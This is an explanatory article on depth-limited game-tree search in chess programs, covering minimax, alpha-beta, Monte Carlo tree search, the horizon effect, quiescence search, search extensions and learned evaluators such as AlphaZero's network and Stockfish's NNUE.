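# The horizon effect and lookahead pathology in depth-limited search with learned evaluation

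## How depth-limited search works

Depth-limited search is a way for a computer program to choose a move by looking ahead. The program generates its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on down to some depth. It then estimates how good each position at that depth is and works backwards from the estimates to the best first move. Shannon (1950) described most of this method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and programs for chess, checkers and Go have used some form of it ever since.

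Depth-limited search can fail in two well-known ways. The *horizon effect* is an error that occurs when the program chooses a move because it delays a consequence past the depth where the search stops, or because it takes a gain early enough to fall within that depth. *Lookahead pathology* occurs when searching deeper, but not to the end of the game, makes decisions worse on average. Both occur because the program relies on estimates of positions it has not played out. In the strongest programs, those estimates now come from neural networks, whose errors can be harder to predict than those of a hand-designed formula.

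### The tree and where it stops

A *game tree* contains every position reachable from a starting position, the root, with a branch for each legal move. One move by one player is a *ply*, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning in checkers. Chess players count White's move and Black's reply as one move, so "three moves deep" means six plies. If a program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it would not need estimates, because it could mark each ending as a win, a loss or a draw and work backward from the endings to find perfect play.

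Shannon showed why no chess program can do this. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side gives about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its opening move. The number of positions grows exponentially with depth. If every position has *W* moves, the tree has *W*<sup>*D*</sup> positions at a depth of *D* plies. Marsland puts *W* at about 35 for chess, which gives 1.5 million positions at four plies and 1.8 billion at six. A program that examines them all needs a computer 35 times as fast to search one ply deeper in the same time.

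So the search has to stop early. The maximum depth it examines is its *horizon*, and a position where it stops and uses an estimate is a *leaf*. The estimate comes from an *evaluator*, a function that takes a position and returns a number without searching further. Shannon's simple evaluator for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total, computed the same way. The king counts for 200 points, so that losing it outweighs everything else.

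Shannon wrote that the principles behind such a formula have "only a kind of statistical validity", and each has counterexamples. The formula can also be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting the pieces puts White a queen ahead, a lead that lasts only one ply. Most later chess programs therefore add a quiescence search, a short extra search from each leaf that runs until no captures or other violent moves are pending.

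### Minimax on four leaves

Once every leaf has a number, the program uses a rule called the *backup* to turn those numbers into values for earlier positions. The classical backup is *minimax*, which takes the maximum where the program is to move and the minimum where the opponent is, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself.

Suppose a program plays White and looks two plies ahead. White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The estimates are in pawns, and higher is better for White.

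| White's move | Black's reply | Estimate at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +3 |
| A | a2 | +5 |
| B | b1 | +2 |
| B | b2 | +9 |

After A, Black would choose a1, so A is worth +3. After B, Black would choose b1, so B is worth +2. The +9 doesn't affect B's value because Black would never allow it. White therefore plays A.

If the evaluator returns +4 for b1 and every other value stays the same, Black's best reply to B is still b1, but B is now worth +4 against +3 for A, so White plays B. If +2 was the correct value, this two-pawn error leaves White a pawn worse off than A would have. With b1 at +2, however, the evaluator could return +3 or +90 for b2 and White would still play A. The effect of an error therefore depends heavily on which leaf it is in. Minimax always copies the root value from one leaf, including that leaf's full error. Deeper trees follow the same rule with more alternations,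 so a four-ply search takes a maximum of minima of maxima of minima.

### Alpha-beta pruning and iterative deepening

Much of a minimax search is wasted work, and the four leaves already show it. Once the program has finished with A, it knows that White can get at least +3. It turns to B, examines b1 and finds +2. Black can therefore hold B to +2 or less, whatever b2 may be worth, so the program can drop B without examining b2. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It keeps a running lower bound, alpha, on what one side can secure and an upper bound, beta, set by what the other side can secure, and it abandons a position as soon as its value can no longer matter. Marsland gives Knuth and Moore's formula for the fewest leaves that such a search must examine, *W*<sup>⌈*D*/2⌉</sup> + *W*<sup>⌊*D*/2⌋</sup> − 1, where the brackets round half the depth up and down. For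 the small tree that is three leaves out of four. For chess at four plies it is about 2,450 out of 1.5 million. As Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts it, ideal pruning lets a program reach depth 10 in the time plain minimax needs for depth 5. The saving changes the cost and leaves the answer alone. Alpha-beta returns the value that full minimax would have returned at that depth, errors included. (Chess programs add other kinds of pruning that discard moves because they look unpromising, and those can change the answer.)

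How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the program had started with B in the original tree, it would have had to examine all four leaves. *Iterative deepening* supplies a good order. The program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, each time trying first the moves that came out best in the previous round. Programmers adopted it around 1970 to control the clock, since a program that has finished its five-ply search always has a move ready if time runs out during the sixth. They were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than a direct search to the final depth. This is partly because the shallow searches add little work. In a full chess tree, the searches to one, two and three plies together examine about 3 per cent as many leaves as the search to four. The rest of the explanation is better ordering,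 and Marsland stresses that the gain appears only if the program stores the best moves from earlier rounds in a table and looks them up.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta programs examine the tree to a roughly even depth, apart from the lines they extend or cut short. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows its tree one leaf at a time, towards the moves that look promising. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a loop with three steps. In the selection step, the program walks down from the root, choosing a move at each position by a fixed formula, until it reaches a position it has not visited. In the evaluation step, it estimates that position's value using random playouts, a hand-written formula or a neural network, and adds the position to the tree. In the backup step, it carries the result back up the path and updates the average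 at every position. If a position has had *n* visits with an average of *Q*, a new result *R* makes the average (*nQ* + *R*)/(*n* + 1). Then the loop starts again from the root. When the search budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or, in some versions, the most visits.

The selection formula has to balance two aims, returning to moves that have done well and trying moves about which little is known. The standard choice, UCB1, comes from the study of gambling on several slot machines with unknown payouts. It picks the move *a* with the highest value of

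$$Q_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where *Q<sub>a</sub>* is the average result of the move so far, from the point of view of the player choosing it, *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 80 to move A with an average of 0.6 and 20 to move B with an average of 0.5, and let *c* be 1. Then A scores 0.6 + 0.24 and B scores 0.5 + 0.48, so the next visit goes to B, the worse move on the evidence so far but also the less certain one. A move with no visits has an infinite bonus, which means that the search tries every move at least once before it repeats any. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced this form of MCTS in 2006, proved that with unlimited visits it settles on the best move. The proof gives little comfort about a search that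 stops after a few hundred.

Backing up averages instead of minimax values can lead a program to choose a move that has a strong reply. A plain average of the original estimates for the four leaves gives +4 for A and +5.5 for B, so a program that visited each leaf equally often would play B and allow Black to reply with b1. MCTS avoids this mistake, given enough visits, because its selection formula also chooses Black's moves from Black's side. The average for B is too high at first, but it falls towards +2 as more and more of the visits below B go to b1.

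Trying every move once is expensive when there are dozens of moves in each position, and later programs use a neural network to narrow the choice. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, the *policy prior*, before any search has taken place. The selection formula, usually called PUCT, then becomes

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where *P<sub>a</sub>* is the prior for the move. Take the same position with 100 visits, and give A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1. A now scores 0.6 + 0.11 and B scores 0.5 + 0.05, so the next visit goes to A. The prior can also starve a move altogether. With *c* at 1, a move that has a prior of 0.001 and no visits has a bonus of only 0.03 after 800 visits to its parent, and a search of that size may never try it.

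PUCT adds a prior to UCB1 and also uses the square root of *N* where UCB1 uses the square root of log *N*. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) notes that nobody has published a full derivation of PUCT from UCB1. According to the paper, researchers generally believe the formula came from experiment, and a theoretical justification followed only in 2020. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural MCTS outside game playing, found that PUCT was the most common selection rule in the publications it covered.

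### Hand-written and learned evaluators

Shannon's formula is a *hand-written evaluator*, in which people chose the features, such as material and mobility, and set the weights. Chess programs refined this design for decades. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, still added up weighted features, though it used many more and some of the tuning was automatic. When such an evaluator misjudges a position, a programmer can in principle find the term that caused the error.

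A *learned evaluator* is one fitted to data by training, and today it is usually a neural network. The best-known example is the network in DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The network takes in a position and returns a policy prior over the moves and a single number, the value, that predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. MCTS uses this value to evaluate the leaves of its search. The network is far slower to compute than a sum of features. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but lost none of their 100 games.

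AlphaZero trains on the results of its own search. The network begins with random weights and the program plays against itself, running 800 simulations (passes through the MCTS loop) for each move. For every position it records two facts: the proportions π in which the search spread its visits over the moves, and the final result of the game, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

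The first term penalises a value *v* that differs from the actual result, the second penalises a prior **p** that differs from the proportions the search arrived at, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small (*c* here is a separate constant). The search usually ends with a better distribution over moves than the prior it started from, so the network learns to give in one evaluation an answer that previously took 800 simulations. The next round of search then starts from that better prior. For chess, this cycle ran through 44 million games in nine hours.

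The value network can still make errors after this training because it learns to predict how games end when AlphaZero plays both sides, which may differ from how they would end with perfect play. It also gets no training on kinds of position that never come up in those games, so it can evaluate them only by generalising from other positions.

Some engines that don't use MCTS also have learned evaluators. Stockfish, whose search descends from alpha-beta, adopted a neural evaluator called NNUE in 2020 (announcement cited in *ChessQA*, 2025). Either minimax or averaging can therefore back up leaf values from an imperfect network, and the choice affects how the network's errors reach the root. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging lets these errors cancel while minimax carries the largest to the root, but they offered this as an explanation of AlphaZero's success and did not test it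 separately.

All of these programs assume, as Plaat states outright, that a deeper search gives a better approximation to the true value of a position. This has mostly held for chess. But researchers in the 1980s constructed games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, and even where depth helps on average, a cutoff can hide the one consequence that matters. What errors result from combining a cutoff with an imperfect estimate? And does a trained neural network with no search program around it make the same errors if it looks ahead internally, representing future moves in its layers and using them to choose the current move?

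## The horizon effect

The horizon effect is an error that occurs regularly when a program combines a search cutoff with an imperfect evaluation. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion then studying computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the term in a conference paper, *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced the effect to an interaction between the evaluator and the rules that end the search. Other programmers had already encountered it. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Gary Boos, who worked on a program called Mr. Turk, was calling it the "Ostrich Effect" in 1971. Berliner distinguished its forms and explained their causes, most fully in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

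In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) starts from the point that anything the evaluator cannot detect at a leaf cannot affect the choice of move. His simplest example is an unfinished exchange, in which a one-ply search takes a rook with its queen because it stops before the recapture.

Quiescence search removes that mistake, but it divides the search into two zones. The program examines every legal move before the leaf and only captures after it. If a threat depends on a quiet move (one that captures nothing), the program can find it only in the first zone. The program can then improve its score by first playing another move that pushes the threat into the second zone.

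### The doomed bishop

Berliner's best-known position shows how this happens. White is to move and has a pawn on e4 and a bishop on a4, which is under attack from a black pawn on b5. Black also has pawns on c5 and d6, a bishop on d7 and a knight on f6. The program searches three plies and then looks at captures only. In the moves below, a capital letter stands for a piece (N is the knight), a move without one is a pawn move, and x marks a capture.

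The search first tries the natural retreat, 1.Bb3. Black answers 1...c4, and the bishop has no safe square. White's best option is to take the pawn on c4 and let Black recapture. On Shannon's scale, White loses 3 points and gains 1, so the line scores −2. The search finds this line because 1...c4 comes at the second ply, where it still considers quiet moves.

Next the program tries 1.e5, which attacks the knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and has lost little, so Black does better with 1...dxe5, winning a pawn. White then plays 2.Bb3, the third ply, and the search stops. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because 2...c4 is not a capture. The line scores −1, which is better than −2, so the program plays 1.e5.

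The bishop still faces the same threat on the next move, and the program has one pawn fewer. Friedel (2020) remarks in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* that a human would notice at a glance that nothing has changed for the bishop. But Black's capture has cleared the d-file, so White can delay again with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3. White has given a rook for a bishop, and the search again stops before ...c4. Berliner expects the program to prefer this to losing the bishop. On Shannon's values, however, giving a rook for a bishop loses 2 points, the same as giving a bishop for a pawn, so smaller terms in the evaluator would have to break the tie.

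The table adds up the costs relative to the starting position, assuming that the bishop takes a pawn before it falls.

| White's play | Score when the program chooses it | Balance once Black has won the bishop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.e5 dxe5, then Bb3 | −1 | −3 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Rxd7 Nxd7, then Bb3 | −3 | −5 |

Berliner used the term *negative horizon effect* for cases where a program creates diversions that delay a consequence without preventing it. He had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning positions in which they were well ahead into hopeless ones.

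### When delay looks better than loss

A delaying move has to force a reply, or the opponent will carry out the threat. The move and the reply together must use up enough plies to push the loss past the horizon. The program will then prefer the move if its visible loss is smaller than the loss it hides.

Some simple algebra shows how far this can go. Suppose a program must search *k* plies to register a loss of size *L*. Each delaying move costs *c*, and each delay with its reply takes two plies. After *m* delays the program would need *k* + 2*m* plies to register the loss, so a search of *D* plies misses it if *k* + 2*m* is greater than *D*. The program prefers the delays if *mc* is less than *L*. It therefore makes the mistake whenever there are enough delaying moves available and some whole number *m* satisfies

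$$\frac{D-k}{2} < m < \frac{L}{c}$$

In the bishop position, *D* and *k* are both 3, *L* is 2 and a pawn is worth 1, so *m* = 1 fits. With a five-ply search, *m* would have to be a whole number between 1 and 2, and there is none, so the program would give up the bishop for a pawn and play on.

The condition describes a single search, but a game contains many. Each search starts from the current position, so material the program has already lost is missing from every branch and doesn't affect the comparison. Each time, the program compares losing one more pawn with losing the whole piece. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a program that gives up pawn after pawn to delay losing a knight. If it gives up five pawns and then loses the knight anyway, it loses 8 points of material instead of 3.

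A single search can also string together several delaying moves. Marsland gives a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop on a1 attacks Black's queen along the long diagonal, with Black's king directly behind it. Black can block the diagonal with four different pawns, and the bishop can take each of them. Black would lose 6 points by giving up the queen for the bishop at once. An eight-ply search can instead use all its plies on the four blocks and captures, and score the result as a loss of four pawns with the queen still on the board. If Black plays that way, the total loss is 10 points.

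A program may also delay a loss by giving up the material that would have compensated for it. In an endgame from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), Black is about to lose a bishop but has pawns that might draw or even win against White's rook. Black should trade the bishop for a pawn while it can. A program that searches eight plies is likely to push a pawn with check instead, because White's forced reply delays the loss of the bishop beyond the search depth. It may then give up its other pawns in the same way and lose the game.

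### Provoking the effect

Human players learned to exploit this. Frederic Friedel, who later co-founded the chess company ChessBase, tested commercial chess computers in 1983 and published the results in a German magazine. He translated and republished the article in 2020. In one of his positions, Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Friedel reports that many programs of the time tried to save it with 1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3. This loses the four pawns that should have won the game, leaving a draw.

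In another position, White has a king and a bishop against pawns and can capture a black knight stranded in the corner on h1. Capturing it loses, because Black's king then walks to d4 and supports the pawns. Against the CC Sensory 9, a popular machine, set to one of its lower levels, Friedel recommended 1.Kf3, which moves away from the knight. The machine could have won with 1...Ke5, but its search found that 2.Kg2 would follow and then the capture of the knight, so it played 1...c4 to delay this. After 2.Bxc4 Ke5 3.Bg8 it gave up a second pawn with 3...b3, and the game was drawn.

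The trick depended on the distance between White's king and the knight. Friedel explains that with the king still on g2, the computer would have found too soon that it could not save the knight, and would have gone on to win. White needed the threat to be close enough for the machine to find, but far enough away that one pawn move would push it back beyond the horizon. The example involves only one machine at a weak setting, and Friedel reconstructed its calculations, but it shows that an opponent who knows roughly where the horizon lies can deliberately set up the conditions for the error.

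### Gains taken at the wrong moment

The cutoff also distorts how a program pursues gains. The program counts a gain only if it occurs before the search stops, so it favors lines that produce one in time, even if the gain is not real or would be larger after waiting. Berliner called this the *positive horizon effect* and wrote that earlier work had largely overlooked it.

In his first example, the gain isn't real. White would like a knight on e5, a strong central square, but Black can drive it back with a move to d6. A five-ply search finds that reply if White plays the knight move first. So the program chooses a line that starts with a pawn exchange and a rook exchange, which take four plies, and moves the knight to e5 on the fifth. The search stops there, one ply before Black's reply. After Black's next move, a new search will find the error, but the pawn exchange can't be undone.

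In two other positions the gain is real, but the program takes it too early. White can open the file at the edge of the board with a pawn capture at any time, and Black cannot prevent it. White should put a rook on the file first. A three-ply search prefers to capture at once and then bring up the rook, because that line ends with White in control of an open file. Black then puts a rook on the same file, and most of the advantage is gone. If White starts with the rook move, the three plies end with Black's rook already on the file, so the score is lower. Chess players have a maxim against opening a file before you are ready to use it. Berliner doubted that anyone could program it easily, since even good players misjudge when they are ready.

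In the last example, White has a pawn two squares from promotion. If White pushes it at once with 1.d7, Black gives up a knight for the pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. White gains 2 points but then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. White could instead play 1.Be5 and 2.Bd4, which Black cannot stop. The pawn then promotes without Black being able to give up the knight for it, and White gains 8 points. The program searches three plies and plays 1.d7 for the 2 points. Berliner likened such a pawn to money in the bank, which a program should not spend before it has compared the ways of spending it.

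Berliner argued that the two effects need different cures. In the negative effect, the main search finds the real threat, but the quiescence search then misses it because it follows narrower rules. The cure is to apply the same rules in both, or to keep a description of each threat the search finds and check for that threat again at the leaves. In the early pawn push, every score is roughly right, and Berliner wrote that nobody could blame even a five-ply search for missing the better plan. The program lacks the knowledge that a gain it has found might be available later in a better form. It needs some way to look for that form, such as detecting that White can attack the knight, and this may not involve searching a tree.

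The division is less clear than the names suggest. Berliner's definition of the negative effect also covers making "an unachievable one appear achievable", which is what happens with the knight on e5. Berliner notes that this error also comes from timing and a leaf that is not quiet. The useful distinction for choosing a remedy is between a false score at the leaf and a correct score for an inferior plan.

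### Moving the horizon

The obvious response is to search further. Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967, the first to play in human tournaments, did so selectively. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, it normally searched five plies before its quiescence search. Whenever a new line became the preferred one, the program followed it for another two plies to check that its advantage held. This check works in the bishop position, because two more plies after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 are enough to reach 2...c4, and the program then drops the sacrifice.

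Berliner called the check a stop-gap. Two more plies give the opponent only one more move, so the check can expose a one-move threat but will miss one that needs two moves. He thought programmers rarely noticed this only because their programs were too weak for two-move threats to be among their main problems. He therefore concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not deal with the effect adequately. He also predicted that programs that relied on exponentially growing searches to discover what mattered in a position would never play at master level.

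Berliner's own laboratory helped refute the prediction. He and his colleagues built a chess machine, Hitech, to run a selective search called B\*, but it played so well with ordinary alpha-beta that they put the original plan aside. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, reported that the program Fritz 3 had just tied for first with Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a speed tournament in Munich. They conceded that deeper search appeared to have largely eliminated horizon-effect problems, except when one occurred in a critical branch.

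McCracken (1995), in *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*, a post to a computer chess newsgroup, explained why searching deeper helps. McCracken had found it hard to construct a sensible position that would fool a search of eight to ten plies or more, because hiding a loss for that long takes several sacrifices, and their combined value (the right-hand side of the inequality above) soon exceeds the loss. If the only delaying moves are pawn sacrifices, a program can hide the loss of a knight behind at most two of them, so a search four plies deeper than the one that first registers the threat will always find the loss. A program can delay the loss of a queen with many more sacrifices, as Kaindl's position shows.

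Friedel's later experience is consistent with this. In 2020 he wrote that current programs solve the rook position in a second or two. When he tried to show readers how a 1983 machine would have played it, he could not make the engine on his web page fail, even with a thousandth of a second per move. *Frederic's chess tales*, his later retelling on ChessBase, calls it almost impossible to trick today's computers in this way. But modern engines also have better evaluators and better rules about which lines to extend, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of depth alone.

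This argument assumes that every delaying move loses something, but McCracken himself pointed out that some lose nothing. A program might chase a valuable enemy piece around the board for several moves without loss, pushing the opponent's slow attack beyond the search horizon. In the inequality, *c* is then zero and *m* has no upper limit, so greater depth never closes the window as long as the chase can continue. The delay can still do damage. McCracken imagined a case in which White could stop the attack by bringing back one defender immediately, but the program uses that piece for the chase instead, and it is out of place by the time the attack comes within the horizon. He admitted that he had trouble constructing actual positions of this kind.

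Berliner and McConnell had published an example the year before. Hitech, playing Black and searching ten plies, moved its queen to d7 after its analysis showed no sign of trouble. White replied by advancing a pawn to d5, which put Black's bishop on e6 in serious danger. Hitech's search had answered the advance with a quiet rook move, which let the bishop stay where it was for another move or two, and even then White could not capture it immediately. This delay pushed the bishop's loss beyond ten plies without giving up any material. The experimental B\* version of Hitech, which concentrates on lines that still hold promise for one side, examined the position after the queen move. It expanded only 118 positions, followed some lines to 14 plies, and spent nearly all its effort on whether the bishop could escape.

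Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, gave a reason in his reply to McCracken to think that such positions come up often enough to matter. An exhaustive search looks for the highest score, and every score is the sum of a true value and an error. The search maximises the error as effectively as the value, so if a line hides a loss, the search will tend to steer towards it. Sheppard said that this happened all the time, especially against opponents strong enough to lead the game in that direction. He nevertheless considered deeper search the only reliable remedy known for evaluation errors.

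Other programmers disagreed about that remedy. In a 1998 exchange preserved by the Chess Programming Wiki, Amir Ban argued that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching every line deeper is a poor way to reduce that exposure. Robert Hyatt wrote in 2006 that extending selected lines can reduce the effect but nothing can eliminate it.

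## Quiescence search and search extensions

Chess programs reduce horizon effects mainly by searching some lines deeper than others. Quiescence search adds captures at the end of every line, and search extensions add plies to lines that look forced or dangerous. Other rules take plies away from lines that look hopeless. This offsets the extra computation, but it can also make the program miss important moves in the lines it shortens.

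### The algorithm

Turing's word for a position that a program can evaluate accurately without further search was "dead", as Marsland notes. The usual way to reach one is to start at each leaf and try captures only:

```
quiesce(position):
    best = evaluate(position)
    for each capture the side to move can make:
        score = -quiesce(position after the capture)
        if score > best:
            best = score
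    return best
```

All scores are from the point of view of the side to move, so the minus sign turns the opponent's score into the mover's. The function calls itself until it runs out of captures, which always happens because every capture takes a piece off the board.

Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn on d5, which a black pawn on e6 defends. No other captures are available. A one-ply search that only counts material after the queen takes the pawn puts White one point ahead. With quiescence search, the program instead calls the function on that position, with Black to move. Black's starting score is −1. Black can take the queen, which leaves White 8 points behind with nothing to capture, so the inner call returns −8 and Black's score for the capture is +8. Black's final score is the higher of −1 and +8. The queen's capture is therefore worth −8 to White, and the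 program chooses another move.

### Standing pat

Quiescence search evaluates the position before trying any moves and uses that value as a lower bound on the score, because the player to move can decline every available capture. Programmers call this *standing pat*, after the poker term for keeping the cards you have.

The same position shows why the bound is necessary. If the main search stops one ply earlier, White is to move and the queen has not yet taken the pawn. White's only capture leads to −8, so a function that had to choose a capture would return −8 even though White has lost nothing. Standing pat returns 0. It also saves a lot of time, since a program using alpha-beta can leave a position at once if the standing score reaches beta.

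The stand-pat bound assumes that some unsearched quiet move would keep the position at least as good as it is now. This is usually true in chess, where having the move is an advantage. It is false in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the mover's position worse. Suppose the only pieces on the board are a white king on d6, a white pawn on e6 and a black king on d8. The game is a draw with correct play if White is to move, but White wins if Black is to move, for example by 1...Ke8 2.e7 Kf7 3.Kd7, and the pawn becomes a queen. A quiescence search that starts with Black to move finds no captures and returns the material count, which has Black only one pawn down, even though Black has to move and therefore loses.

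Forks cause the same error in ordinary middlegames. If an enemy knight forks a rook and a queen, the side to move can usually save only one of them, but the stand-pat score still counts both. When the king is in check, the player has to respond, so many programs drop the stand-pat score and search every legal reply.

### Which moves to admit

The obvious way to catch quiet threats, such as the pawn advance in Berliner's position, is to include more moves in the quiescence search. Marsland describes programs ranging from those that followed a single exchange on one square to those that tried all captures and all replies to check. Ideally, he wrote, the search would also include selected checks and pawn advances close to promotion, but programs often examined these only in simple endgames.

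Each extra move that the quiescence search considers adds work at every leaf of the main search. If it considers three moves per position and runs for four plies, it can reach 81 positions from a single leaf. With six moves per position it can reach 1,296, and with all 35 it can reach 1.5 million, as many as the main search reaches in four plies from the root. Pruning greatly reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with depth. A program that includes checks also needs a separate limit on them, because a check need not remove a piece from the board and the two sides can repeat a check and an escape forever.

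Marsland judged in 1991 that the existing methods were simple and reasonably effective but handled forks and threats of checkmate poorly. Some commercial programs of the time skipped the extra search and instead calculated directly which side would come out ahead if both kept capturing on a square.

The clearest figures on how much quiescence search adds to playing strength come from hobby programmers. In *Quiescence Search doesn't improve strength* (2021), a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, a programmer posting as lithander started with an engine that counted only material and played improved versions against it. The results are in Elo rating points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent.

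| Added to a material-only engine | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Quiescence search | 50 |
| Piece-square tables | 200 |
| Both | 500 |

Piece-square tables give each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. By subtraction, removing quiescence search from the engine that had both it and piece-square tables would lower the engine's rating by about 300 points, and it would then score roughly 15 per cent against the full version. Another programmer in the thread gained 600 points by adding both to an engine called Rustic. One likely reason for the interaction is that a program that only counts material has no basis for choosing a move in a quiet position, however accurately it calculates captures.

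These were very simple engines, and the measurements came from games between versions of the same program. They show that the extra search matters a lot to a basic engine with a fixed formula, but they don't measure how much a strong current engine, which has other ways of finding the same captures, would lose without it. One participant, Uri Blass, pointed out that the gain can't keep growing with depth, since a program that could search to the end of the game would need neither addition.

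### Extending forced lines

Search extensions apply within the main search, where the program considers every kind of move. The oldest common rule adds one ply to a line for each check in it. A check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the extra ply adds relatively few positions to the search. Checks are also among the best delaying moves, because the opponent must respond to them immediately.

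Without extensions, *m* delays hide a loss that takes *k* plies to register if *k* + 2*m* > *D*, the inequality from the previous section. If every delay is a check and the rule adds a ply for each check, the line runs to *D* + *m* plies, and the program misses the loss only if *m* > *D* − *k*. Hiding the same loss therefore takes about twice as many checks. A single check is still enough if *D* = *k*, when the search without extensions is only just deep enough to find the loss.

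In the late 1980s, Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu, who built the chess machine Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon, proposed the *singular extension*. It searches a move deeper if that move is much better than every alternative, whether or not a check is involved. The program first finds the best move and its score. It then searches the other moves, usually to a smaller depth, to see whether any comes within a set margin of that score. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it at least one ply deeper. For example, when White has just captured a queen, the recapture is singular if it leads to a level position while every other move leaves Black 9 points down.

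This suits the horizon effect, since the forced reply to a delaying move is usually much better than the alternatives. The rule works less well when a player has several equally good ways to delay. In Kaindl's position from the previous section, Black can block the diagonal with any of four pawns, so no single block stands out at the start.

Singular extensions add a lot of playing strength in practice. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, a Stockfish developer note republished by the website Next Chess Move, reports a test that switched off one search feature at a time and played 60,000 games for each, with a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo. Stockfish lost 60 Elo without singular extensions and 2 Elo without razoring, an old rule that cuts short the search of positions that already look bad. The test used short games and a version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluator.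 Because the other features stayed on and could partly compensate for the missing one, 60 Elo may understate what the engine gains from extensions as a group.

### Searching some lines less

Programs have time for extensions only because they save time elsewhere. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, the time-saving rules described here rely on guesses, and a wrong guess can cut the decisive move from the search.

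*Null-move pruning* uses the idea behind standing pat to test whether a position can be pruned. The program lets the side to move pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches the opponent's replies two or three plies less deeply. If the score still reaches beta, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program prunes the position without searching any real moves.

The null-move test fails in zugzwang for the same reason as standing pat. In the ending above, Black could hold the draw by passing, but every legal move loses. Searching deeper after the pass doesn't fix the mistake, because the pass itself is illegal. Programs therefore turn off the test when the side to move is in check or has only a king and pawns, and some confirm the result with a reduced-depth search of legal moves. Searching less deeply after a null move can also hide threats. With eight plies left,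 a normal move leaves seven for the reply, but a null move with a reduction of three leaves four, so the search can miss a threat that takes the opponent five plies to carry out.

With *late-move reductions*, the program sorts the moves in a position from most to least promising, searches the first few to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves does better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth. A quiet move near the end of the list might win by force in nine plies, but if the program searches only six, it looks like a poor move. The reductions also add up. If a plan needs three such moves in one line, the reductions could total nine plies, so a nominal 20-ply search may stop after 11 plies on that line. Iterative deepening searches the plan more deeply in each round, so the program often finds it late instead of missing it.

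With these rules, the depth of a program's horizon varies from line to line. The program searches forcing lines more deeply than lines that begin with moves it has ranked low, and an opponent's best plan may lie on one of the shallower lines.

Marsland wrote in 1991 that forward pruning, which removes moves without proof that they cannot matter, was generally unreliable and best avoided, though he thought the null move might help. Butner, in *A neural network-based chess engine capable of natural language commentary*, credits pruning with most of the progress that classical engines made over the following decades. Opinion probably changed partly because the methods Marsland criticised often discarded a move on its immediate value, while null-move pruning and late-move reductions run a short search before discarding one.

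Current engines still discard some moves on the evaluation alone. slama.dev's *NNUEs and Where to Find Them* explains *futility pruning*, in which the program adds a margin that depends on the remaining depth to the evaluation of a quiet position. It skips a quiet move if the total does not exceed alpha. Suppose the position is worth −5 to the side to move, the margin is 2 and alpha is 0. The total is −3, so the program skips the quiet moves because they seem unable to make up the difference. If one of them forces checkmate, the −5 was wrong, but the program skips that move too. The evaluator therefore affects which lines the program searches as well as how it scores the positions where they end.

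### How Stockfish trains its network

Stockfish's evaluator is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to *Chess AI* (2021), Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record where the pieces stand in relation to the kings. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recomputing it, which makes the network fast enough for an alpha-beta search. Stockfish's first version of NNUE was about half as fast as the hand-written evaluator it replaced, but its evaluations were accurate enough to make up for the lost speed. Stockfish has had no hand-written evaluator since version 16.1.

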